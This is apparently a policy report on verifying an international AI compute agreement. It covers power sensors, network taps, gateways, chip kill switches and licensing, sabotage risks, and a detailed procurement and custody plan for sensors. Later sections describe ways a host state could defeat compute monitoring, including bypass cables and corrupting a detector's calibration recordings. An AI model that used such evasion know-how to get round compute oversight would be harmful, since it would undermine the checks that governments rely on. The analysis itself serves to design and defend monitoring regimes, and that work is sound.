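**Clip-on power sensors.** How much a power sensor reveals depends on what the monitor does with the readings. In the simplest method that Baker and colleagues describe, the sensor only has to show how many hours the chips were running. The monitor compares this with the time that the declared work should have taken:

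chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a real job achieves. Suppose a host has 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The chips run for 30 days, which is 720,000 chip-hours, and the host declares a training run of 10²⁴ operations. If the monitor assumes 50% utilization, the run accounts for about 556,000 chip-hours. The other 164,000 or so are unexplained, and the host could have used them for something forbidden.

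The host may also be innocent. If its engineers achieved a utilization of only 39%, the declared run would have taken nearly all of the 720,000 hours. The monitor could reduce such false alarms by checking whether the pattern of power use over time matches the declared work. But the host would then have to accept frequent, precise readings, from which a spy could learn a good deal about what the chips are doing.

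**Passive network taps.** Data travels between racks as light in glass fibres. A passive splitter diverts part of that light into a second fibre and needs no electricity. It can't alter the traffic, although a broken one would interrupt the line. The risk of spying comes from the recorder on the second fibre, which receives a copy of all the traffic.

The recorder also has to be fairly powerful. Baker and colleagues give 100 gigabytes a second as a rate for links between servers, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The recorder must therefore keep only a random sample or process the data immediately, and immediate processing would require a fast chip of the kind that is hard to inspect. If the host encrypts the traffic, it must also share the keys for the recorder to be of any use.

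Baker and colleagues also mention an optional check in which a tap with a channel into the cluster would upload enough data to fill most of the cluster's memory, then request it back, leaving little room for undeclared work. But a tap that can write to the chips' memory is no longer passive, so a host that had agreed to a passive tap should treat this as a request for a different device.

**In-line network devices.** All the traffic on a line has to pass through an in-line device. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would sit where a data center connects to the outside world. Its purpose is to stop a host from smuggling out the results of forbidden work, and it handles outgoing data roughly like this:

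1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header in which a host could hide a message. Where the new values have to be random, each side contributes numbers and the gateway combines them, so neither side controls the result.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because a host could also send a message through the gaps between packets.
3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the monitor, on a separate fibre.
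4. A passive splitter on that fibre gives the host its own copy, so the host can check that nothing else is leaving.

This is a clever defense against spying because the host can compute the hashes itself and compare them, so it doesn't have to trust the processor that computes them. But the splitters only let the two sides watch the traffic. If the gateway stopped forwarding it, the host would know at once, but the data center would still be offline.

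The host could keep a bypass cable for emergencies, but the cable would need a seal that both sides check, because a dishonest host could use it to avoid the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect to divide the work among many smaller devices, perhaps one for each large group of chips. This would limit the damage if one device failed, but not if every device contained a payload.

Cankaya and colleagues also make a suggestion that could help a saboteur. They propose that the gateway add fake hardware failures that look real from outside, so that a host can't send a secret message by pretending that its hardware has failed at a chosen moment. They estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 real hardware failures a day. A host that had also agreed to an unknown number of fake ones would find it hard to notice a few more caused by a saboteur. Ordinary breakdowns helped hide Stuxnet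 at Natanz in a similar way.

### Locks that stop chips by design

A lock that can disable chips raises a different objection, because its function is disclosed. Koopmanschap and Barten find kill switches in four of the eight proposals they compare. Under the draft agreement, an Executive Council could disable chips remotely if it could not verify that their owner was complying. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and might admit others later. A third country that joined would be giving those two the power to disable chips in its data centers.

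Inspection can't settle the dispute over who may use the lock and when. The host could take a hundred locks apart, find that they all match the drawings, and still object. China's questions to Nvidia about the H20 were partly about this kind of control.

Whether chips are locked by a kill switch or by offline licensing matters, especially in a crisis. A kill switch stops the chips when it receives a command, so a host can block it by cutting the outside line. Under offline licensing, each chip slows down or stops unless it receives a new licence, signed by the monitor, before the old one expires. If licences last 30 days, a host that cuts the line has at most 30 days before its chips slow down or stop. A monitor that wanted to do harm could withhold licences, and a third country might get the same result by blocking their delivery.

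A tamper-proof enclosure can be more dangerous than either. Scher and Thiergart describe one that would surround an AI chip and its secure processor, and that might destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. They estimate that engineers could develop it in one or two years and fit it to existing chips after about another year of production. Because such an enclosure would already contain a destructive payload, a saboteur would only need to make its tamper sensor give a false alarm. At $30,000 a chip, false alarms in 10,000 enclosures would destroy chips worth $300 million.

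Hackers are a danger too. Anyone who broke into a lock, or stole the key that signs its licences, would have the same power over the chips as the treaty body. Baker and colleagues cite a report from Intel that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the hardware security technologies of Intel and its competitor AMD.

Any shutdown could require approval from several parties, which would protect the host from one hostile member but not from a coalition. Baker and colleagues also describe a version in which the monitor can see licences but not refuse them. A small, known set of the host's own chips would issue the licences, and the monitor would watch everything those chips send and receive. They note that someone could deny the host its licences by sabotaging these chips, and they suggest keeping spares in highly secure places. This version should be much easier for a host to accept.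 Supporters of the draft agreement would probably think it too weak, because the monitor would learn of a violation but could not stop it.

### Why a host might refuse

The first reason a host could give for refusing all of these devices is that nobody can yet provide the assurance it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level of assurance includes destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. Brundage and colleagues call the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". They were writing about audits of AI, but a host asked to trust a rival's devices would need checks at least as demanding.

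The host could also object to the plan as a whole. The draft agreement would move nearly all AI chips into declared facilities, and its commentary states that concentrated chips are easier to disable. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an advantage that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. A general in the host country could reasonably see the facilities as a list of targets, each containing a rival's equipment and easy to turn off, even if none of the sensors had been sabotaged.

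Refusing devices also doesn't have to mean refusing all monitoring. The host could offer interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which Baker and colleagues think could be ready sooner than the technical methods. It could send records of its work to a separate computing cluster, guarded by both sides, where the monitor would re-run random parts to check them. (The idea of re-running segments of training goes back at least to work by Jia and colleagues in 2021 and Shavit in 2023.)

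Re-running declared work does not reveal undeclared work. The monitor would have to rely on people to report it, but a state can choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. Without devices, a monitor would probably not learn enough to justify limiting its own AI.

### Why a host might accept

The best reply to a host worried about sabotage is that its data center is already full of foreign equipment it has never taken apart. American operators buy huge numbers of Chinese optical transceivers, and Chinese companies have bought many Nvidia chips. If the host helped design a small power sensor, watched its production and took samples apart, the sensor would be among the most thoroughly examined equipment in the building.

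This argument overlooks that a company selling transceivers wants to sell more of them next year, whereas a monitor may be a military rival that knows exactly where each device will go. This difference matters less for a sensor that cannot interrupt anything, and the host can keep checking the spares for hidden explosives.

The host would also benefit, since its rival would have to accept the same equipment. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centers, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines narrow-purpose devices in each data center with a shared facility that both sides have verified. They chose pessimistic assumptions, including that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might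 have to cover that work.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. If so, a host would have less reason to fear spying, but the argument doesn't cover sabotage.

Finally, a host that refuses monitoring devices may have to accept inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips, which the draft agreement initially provides for. An inspector beside an open server can do more damage than a sensor clipped around a cable, though an escort can at least see what the inspector is doing.

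The arguments for accepting seals, cameras with an agreed view and clip-on sensors outweigh the arguments for refusing them. The case for refusal is much stronger for locks that a rival controls. Network taps and gateways are harder to judge. A host could probably accept a passive tap if the host controlled everything that left the recorder. A gateway would also need a bypass acceptable to both sides, and nobody seems to have designed one.

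### No agreement yet

As of December 2026, no agreement publicly known to be in force places foreign monitoring devices in AI data centers. In September, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still described international AI agreements as something for the future. The paper covers how to check where exported chips end up and who uses them. Its methods include video inspections of data centers and live walkthroughs in which a remote auditor tells someone on site where to point the camera.

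The paper presents export controls as a chance to test methods that a treaty could use later. The first foreign cameras in AI data centers might therefore be installed as a condition of buying American chips. Such a trial would show whether the equipment works. It would reveal much less about whether a rival would accept it, because the buyers would have no cameras in American data centers in return.

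## A procurement and custody plan for AI monitoring devices

A buyer of American chips might have to accept whatever monitoring cameras the seller sent, but two rivals signing a treaty would have to agree on who makes, transports and may open the devices. They could draw most of their plan from arms control, nuclear safeguards and ordinary supply-chain standards, although nobody has tried combining them.

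Baker and colleagues suggest measuring chip use with electricity meters on the unit that distributes power to each server. If a data center had 100,000 AI chips, eight to a server, the host would need 12,500 clip-on power sensors to put one on each server.

### Who should supply the sensors

| Source | What the host has to fear | What the monitor has to fear |
|---|---|---|
| The host | Little, unless a third country reaches its suppliers | Sensors built to give false readings |
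| The monitor | A hidden payload | Tampering after delivery |
| A neutral third party | A supplier that the monitor or another country has infiltrated | A supplier that the host or another country has infiltrated |
| Random purchase on the open market | A backdoor in every unit of that model, or tampering after purchase | The same |

Nuclear inspectors already use some equipment that belongs to the host. Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, explain that the IAEA has more facilities to monitor without a matching increase in budget, while plant operators often have similar instruments of their own. One Sandia system, tested at Springfields in Britain, copies the data from an operator's instrument as close to the sensor as possible and sends the copy to inspectors without disturbing the plant. A data center host would probably like this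 arrangement, because it would use its own meters and the only foreign part would be the copying device.

The monitor would like it less. Tolk and Zendel (2009) warn in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* that safeguards may be easier to defeat when the operator knows exactly how an instrument performs. The IAEA therefore keeps shared equipment under seal, and the operator may open it only when agency staff are present.

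A neutral supplier, chosen as a compromise, would expose both sides to anyone who infiltrates the company. When Hezbollah bought the sabotaged pagers, it thought it was buying a Taiwanese brand through European firms. A small manufacturer would also have to keep out two powerful intelligence services, each with a reason to infiltrate it before the other does.

Buying at random protects against a saboteur who doesn't know which units matter. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends "blind" purchases that hide what the equipment is for, and keeping the time between the decision to buy and delivery as short as possible. This works well for a few dozen sensors, but an order for thousands of identical ones would attract attention. Commercial sensors may also contain radios and processors whose full design the buyer never sees.

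The Canadian guidance recommends avoiding custom configurations because they make it easier for attackers to target a buyer, but it also says that customisation makes substitutes easier to detect. The parties could get some of both benefits by buying ordinary parts blind and assembling them on a circuit board of their own design.

Brotz also mentions that the host and the monitor could each provide some of the components and assemble the equipment together. For a power sensor, the host could make the casing and power supply, the parts most likely to conceal an explosive or start a fire. The monitor could supply the sensing coil and the chip that signs the readings, the parts most likely to give false data. Each side would still need to inspect the other's parts, since a magnet in the casing, for example, might distort the measurement. But this seems the best option, because neither side would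 have to accept a complete device from the other.

### One sensor from design to disposal

The parties would need to order about 15,000 sensors: 12,500 to install, 300 for each side to tear down, and 1,900 spares.

| Step | Who holds the sensor | What both sides record | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed design | Nobody yet; each side has the full design | Drawings, parts, source code and permitted functions | Production does not start |
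| Observed manufacture | The factory, with observers from both sides | Serial number, weight, X-ray and source of each part | The line stops and both sides seal the batch |
| Sealed transport | Couriers from both sides | Seals, route, times and every handover | The whole crate stays out of use |
| Random selection | A joint store that neither side can open alone | The draw and the chosen serial numbers | Both sides repeat the draw |
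| Teardown | Each side's own laboratory | Photographs, chip images and chemical tests | Installation stops and both sides open sealed spares together |
| Escorted installation | The host's technician, with an inspector watching | Serial number, server, seal and test reading | A spare replaces the sensor, which goes to the joint store |
| Repair | The joint store | The fault, the last readings and who removed the sensor | Both sides take the sensor apart together |
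| Firmware change | The joint store, until both sides approve the new memory chips | The reason, source code and hash | The old version stays, or the affected servers stop |
| Removal and disposal | The joint store, then a shredder | Final examination and destruction | Both sides search for any missing sensor |

The third column records what the Canadian guidance calls provenance: where a device came from, who has owned it, where it has been and what has changed. Both sides should keep identical copies of this record for as long as the agreement lasts. Maneki writes that State Department staff in Moscow normally changed posts every two years, so responsibility for the typewriter inventory kept changing. Treaty inspectors would probably rotate similarly.

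Observers matter most at the factory. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) says that hidden hardware is most likely to be added during design or manufacture. Altered firmware is more likely to be added during programming, repair or refurbishment, when technicians have a legitimate reason to rewrite it. The paper adds that no single company sees the whole supply chain. Observers at the assembly plant would not see the factory that made the processor, so the laboratories would have to examine the processor too.

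NIST (2022) demonstrates how organisations can check that the parts and firmware of the computers they buy are genuine. A host that suspects the manufacturer can't take the manufacturer's word for this, so it would have to compare each delivery with the agreed design and with the X-rays from the assembly line.

Couriers from both sides should stay with the sensor crates throughout transit. Seals alone would not protect the sensors against the adversary Tolk and Zendel assume, who can make exact counterfeits of the enclosures.

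Neither side should control the draw. Each could write down a number from 1 to 15,000 and put it in an envelope. They would open both envelopes together, add the numbers, and subtract 15,000 if the total was more than 15,000. The result would be the serial number of the chosen sensor. If either side picked its number at random, the other could not influence which sensor was chosen. To choose hundreds of sensors, they could use two much longer numbers to start a published random-number program.

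Tearing down hundreds of clean sensors would be dull work, and a bored technician could miss something. The NSA official in charge of the typewriter search offered $5,000 to anyone who found a bug. A host could also offer a reward and mix in a few sensors that its own engineers had altered, to test whether the laboratory notices them.

The clamp has to go around a single wire, because the currents in a cable's outgoing and return wires cancel out. To install it, the host's electrician would therefore have to work on the power distribution unit while an inspector watched, under escort rules like those in START.

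If 2% of the sensors failed each year, the host would have to replace 250, or about five a week. Tolk and Zendel acknowledge that the IAEA's rule against an operator opening shared equipment alone may cause problems when something breaks. A clip-on sensor can fail without stopping its server, so the monitor would mostly just lose some readings while waiting for an inspector. Technicians should replace the failed sensor with a spare and never put the failed one back into service. Thieves may have used returns to get altered Ledger wallets back into shops.

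The IAEA's rule that it must approve and install every patch itself would not suit firmware changes on these devices, because a host that feared the monitor would want an equal say. Both sides would build the new program and compare the results. They would then write it to permanent memory chips, read a random sample of the chips directly, and install the rest together. No laptop would ever connect to a sensor, which would close the route that Stuxnet used.

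The host should also remove 100 working sensors every year for teardown, half chosen at random and half chosen by the host, which would not have to give reasons. The teardowns could find changes made after installation, and they would let the host examine a suspicious sensor without alerting the monitor. Israel attacked early after learning that Hezbollah had sent three pagers away for tests, but routine yearly removals would reveal little about the host's suspicions. With 250 failures and 100 removals a year, 1,900 spares would last a little over five years.

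Retired sensors may still contain readings and secret keys. The Canadian guidance warns that discarded parts can expose data or end up on the grey market, so the two sides should destroy every sensor and check its serial number against the list. Before the sensors are destroyed, the host could X-ray as many as it liked, so a saboteur would risk discovery even after the agreement ended.

### Tearing down 300 sensors

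If the monitor has altered 1% of the 12,500 sensors, or 125, a host that tears down 300 at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one, by the formula used earlier for 1,000 meters. If the monitor has altered only one, the chance is 300 in 12,500, or 2.4%. Drawing from all 15,000 leaves the first figure at 95% and lowers the second to 2%. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered sensor it opens.

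The last column of this table assumes that a sabotaged sensor can harm only its own server.

| Altered sensors | Chance of catching at least one | Chips at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 8 |
| 10 | 22% | 80 |
| 28 | 49% | 224 |
| 125 | 95% | 1,000 |

Sampling protects the host only if the design also limits what each sensor can do. If each sensor can affect only eight chips, a saboteur willing to accept roughly even odds of discovery could alter 28 sensors and threaten 224 chips, about 0.2% of the data center. Most hosts could tolerate that risk. But if a single sensor could shut down the whole building, the saboteur would need to alter only one, and the host would almost certainly miss it.

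### Limiting the damage from one sensor

A clip-on sensor needs no electrical contact with the circuit that powers the server. For example, the host could power the sensor from a separate low-voltage line that cuts out above two watts. The sensor should have no battery, since a battery stores energy and can hide explosives, as it did in the pagers.

The design should also exclude any radio, and the host's metal casing would help block signals to or from a hidden one. Readings could leave through an optical fibre that carries light only outwards, with no receiver in the sensor for commands. Hidden sabotage could still respond to triggers such as a date or a pattern in the current.

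Staggered installation would help against some of these triggers. If the host installed 1,250 sensors a month, a payload that waited for 35 days of operation, as an early version of Stuxnet did, would go off in the first group before most of the others were installed. Staggering would not help against a payload set for a particular date, which would go off in every installed sensor at once. To check for such a payload, the host could keep a few dozen sensors in a blast-resistant room with their clocks set six months ahead, though this would work only if at least one of them contained the payload.

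A casing with little empty space would leave less room for an explosive, and a steel tray between the sensor and the server might reduce the damage, but none of these limits would make an explosive harmless.

Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chips during design and manufacture. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, so the host should assume that a bad sensor may get through.

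### How the plan would have handled past cases

| Case | What would probably have caught it | What would have limited the harm | What would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow typewriters | Couriers through customs; a large random teardown | A shielded casing | Radio sweeps; X-rays of the power parts alone |
| Stuxnet | Direct reading of the controllers' memory | Permanent memory; no laptops; separate instruments | Transport seals; teardown on delivery; a short acceptance test |
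| Intercepted routers | Couriers from both sides; comparison with the agreed design | A one-way link that stops the beacon from receiving anything | An ordinary factory seal; a test of normal use |
| Lebanon pagers | Observed manufacture; chemical tests during teardown | No radio and no remote commands | Random selection alone; airport scanners; unbroken seals |
| Ledger wallets | Opening a few and comparing the boards | Shielding; destruction of returned units | The maker's authenticity test; shrink wrap |

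No single step would have worked in every case. More secure transport would probably have protected the typewriters and routers, but the pagers already contained explosives when they were shipped. Careful teardowns might have caught everything except Stuxnet, which reached controllers that Iran had already installed.

Sample size would have mattered a lot in Moscow, where 13 of about 250 typewriters contained implants. Taking apart 50 at random would have given about a 95% chance of opening at least one with an implant. A larger sample would not have helped with the pagers, since every one was rigged.

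Some of these safeguards would also have made the equipment useless. A pager without a radio can't receive messages, and a router with a one-way link can't function. A power sensor is easier to protect because it doesn't need to do as much.

The plan does well in this comparison partly because it draws on the same cases. A saboteur would know the plan and look for something that none of its steps covers.

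### When the host falsifies the readings

The plan gives the host a lot of access, which would also help a host that wanted to cheat. Tolk and Zendel write that when the IAEA assesses shared equipment, it assumes an adversary who knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and can reach any cable outside the sealed enclosures. A host that had torn down 300 sensors would closely match this adversary.

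The host could falsify a reading without opening the sensor, for example by powering part of a server through a second cable that bypassed the clamp. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the readings with the building's cooling and electrical equipment. A clamp can also miss current when the host isn't cheating. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the auxiliary power supply of one AI chip, and it missed the current that the chip drew through its motherboard slot.

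Kimpson tested whether the current could reveal training that an operator had disguised as permitted work. The operator could run any software on the chip but could not touch the probe, which is roughly the situation the custody plan tries to create. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering users' requests, and raised an alarm when the current looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within about three seconds.

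But the program needed recordings of permitted work for comparison, and a dishonest host could corrupt them. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The program then missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms to reveal the problem. To do the same in a real data center, a host would have to run training for a minute and a half during about 28 minutes of calibration.

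Kimpson therefore recommends that the monitor witness the recordings and spread them over several days. In a rougher test, recordings from a single session led the program to flag 29% of the same kind of permitted work on other days. The monitor should also test the alarm by running training that resembles whatever the host might hide, because ordinary training still set off the alarm after the recordings had been corrupted. This would require the host to let inspectors spend several sessions near its servers, although it might have accepted sensors partly to keep inspectors out.

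Sharing the readings is also difficult because the host wants to see everything that leaves its building. Tolk and Zendel advise against giving an operator any data until it has declared what it did, because the operator could adjust its declaration to exploit measurement errors. This precaution matters less in a data center, where the host can put its own meter on the same wire. Still, the host could submit a hash of its declaration before seeing each day's readings, which would take almost no effort and prevent later changes.

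Genuine power readings also leave some room for cheating. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how much computing a party could hide, given a record of its power use. Kimpson reports that this limit becomes much tighter if the monitor can also re-run the declared work. A power sensor would therefore be a poor choice as the only evidence of compliance, however well the parties safeguarded it.

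### Cost and delay

The sensors would be cheap by the standards of an AI data center. At an assumed $500 each, 15,000 sensors would cost $7.5 million. At $30,000 each, the 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, so the sensors would add 0.25% to the cost of the chips. The observers, couriers and laboratories could easily cost more than the sensors.

Delay could cost much more than the sensors. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, each day they all stand idle costs about $1.6 million. The test-ban protocol gave the host up to 45 days to approve the monitor's equipment. A wait that long would cost the host about $74 million, almost ten times the price of the sensors. The parties should therefore finish the design and the first teardowns while the building is still under construction.

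Installation need not hold up the whole data center. If each escorted team could install 20 sensors a day, three teams would need about ten months, which matches the staggered schedule. Some servers would have to stop briefly while an electrician reached the right wire.

Inspectors can also run short of supplies unexpectedly. The NSA had used 10,000 sheets of Polaroid film for X-rays by the time it found the first typewriter implant, and Maneki reports that Polaroid made only about 3,000 sheets a year. A laboratory that had never examined 300 sensors in a row would probably run short of something too, so a rehearsal would be worth the money.

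The parties would also save money by planning for both sides' checks from the start. Tolk and Zendel say that adding authentication to a finished design has proved expensive and may be impossible.

### False alarms and false accusations

Kimpson's program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, 12,500 sensors would send the monitor about 1,400 false alarms an hour. This figure is only illustrative, because one alarm is too few to establish a rate and Kimpson did not test a sensor shared by eight chips. But the monitor couldn't send an inspector to every alarm. It could instead wait for similar alarms from many servers over several days, since large-scale training would use more than one server.

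An alarm would mean that a chip had done something its owner had not declared. That might be a harmless scientific calculation, so the alarm would also not prove a violation. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation before anyone accuses the operator.

The host could also make false accusations, for example if its laboratory found an unfamiliar part that a supplier had substituted without telling anyone. The provenance records could often explain the difference.

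To escape monitoring, a host could also plant an implant itself and claim to have found it, so a discovery in the host's own laboratory would prove little to anyone else. The two sides could check by opening the sealed spares together. If someone had altered 1% of all the sensors before the draw, about 19 of the 1,900 spares should have the same implant. But if someone had altered only one sensor, the spares would all be clean, and an honest host could not prove what it had found.

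An AI agreement could avoid the weakness in START's rule on impounding equipment by letting the host remove any sensor immediately, without proving anything, as long as it accepted a replacement or switched off the server. A host that refused one sensor would lose the use of eight chips, and one that refused all 12,500 would have to shut down the data center. The host could therefore always protect itself from the sensors, but it could not keep training in secret while it argued about them.
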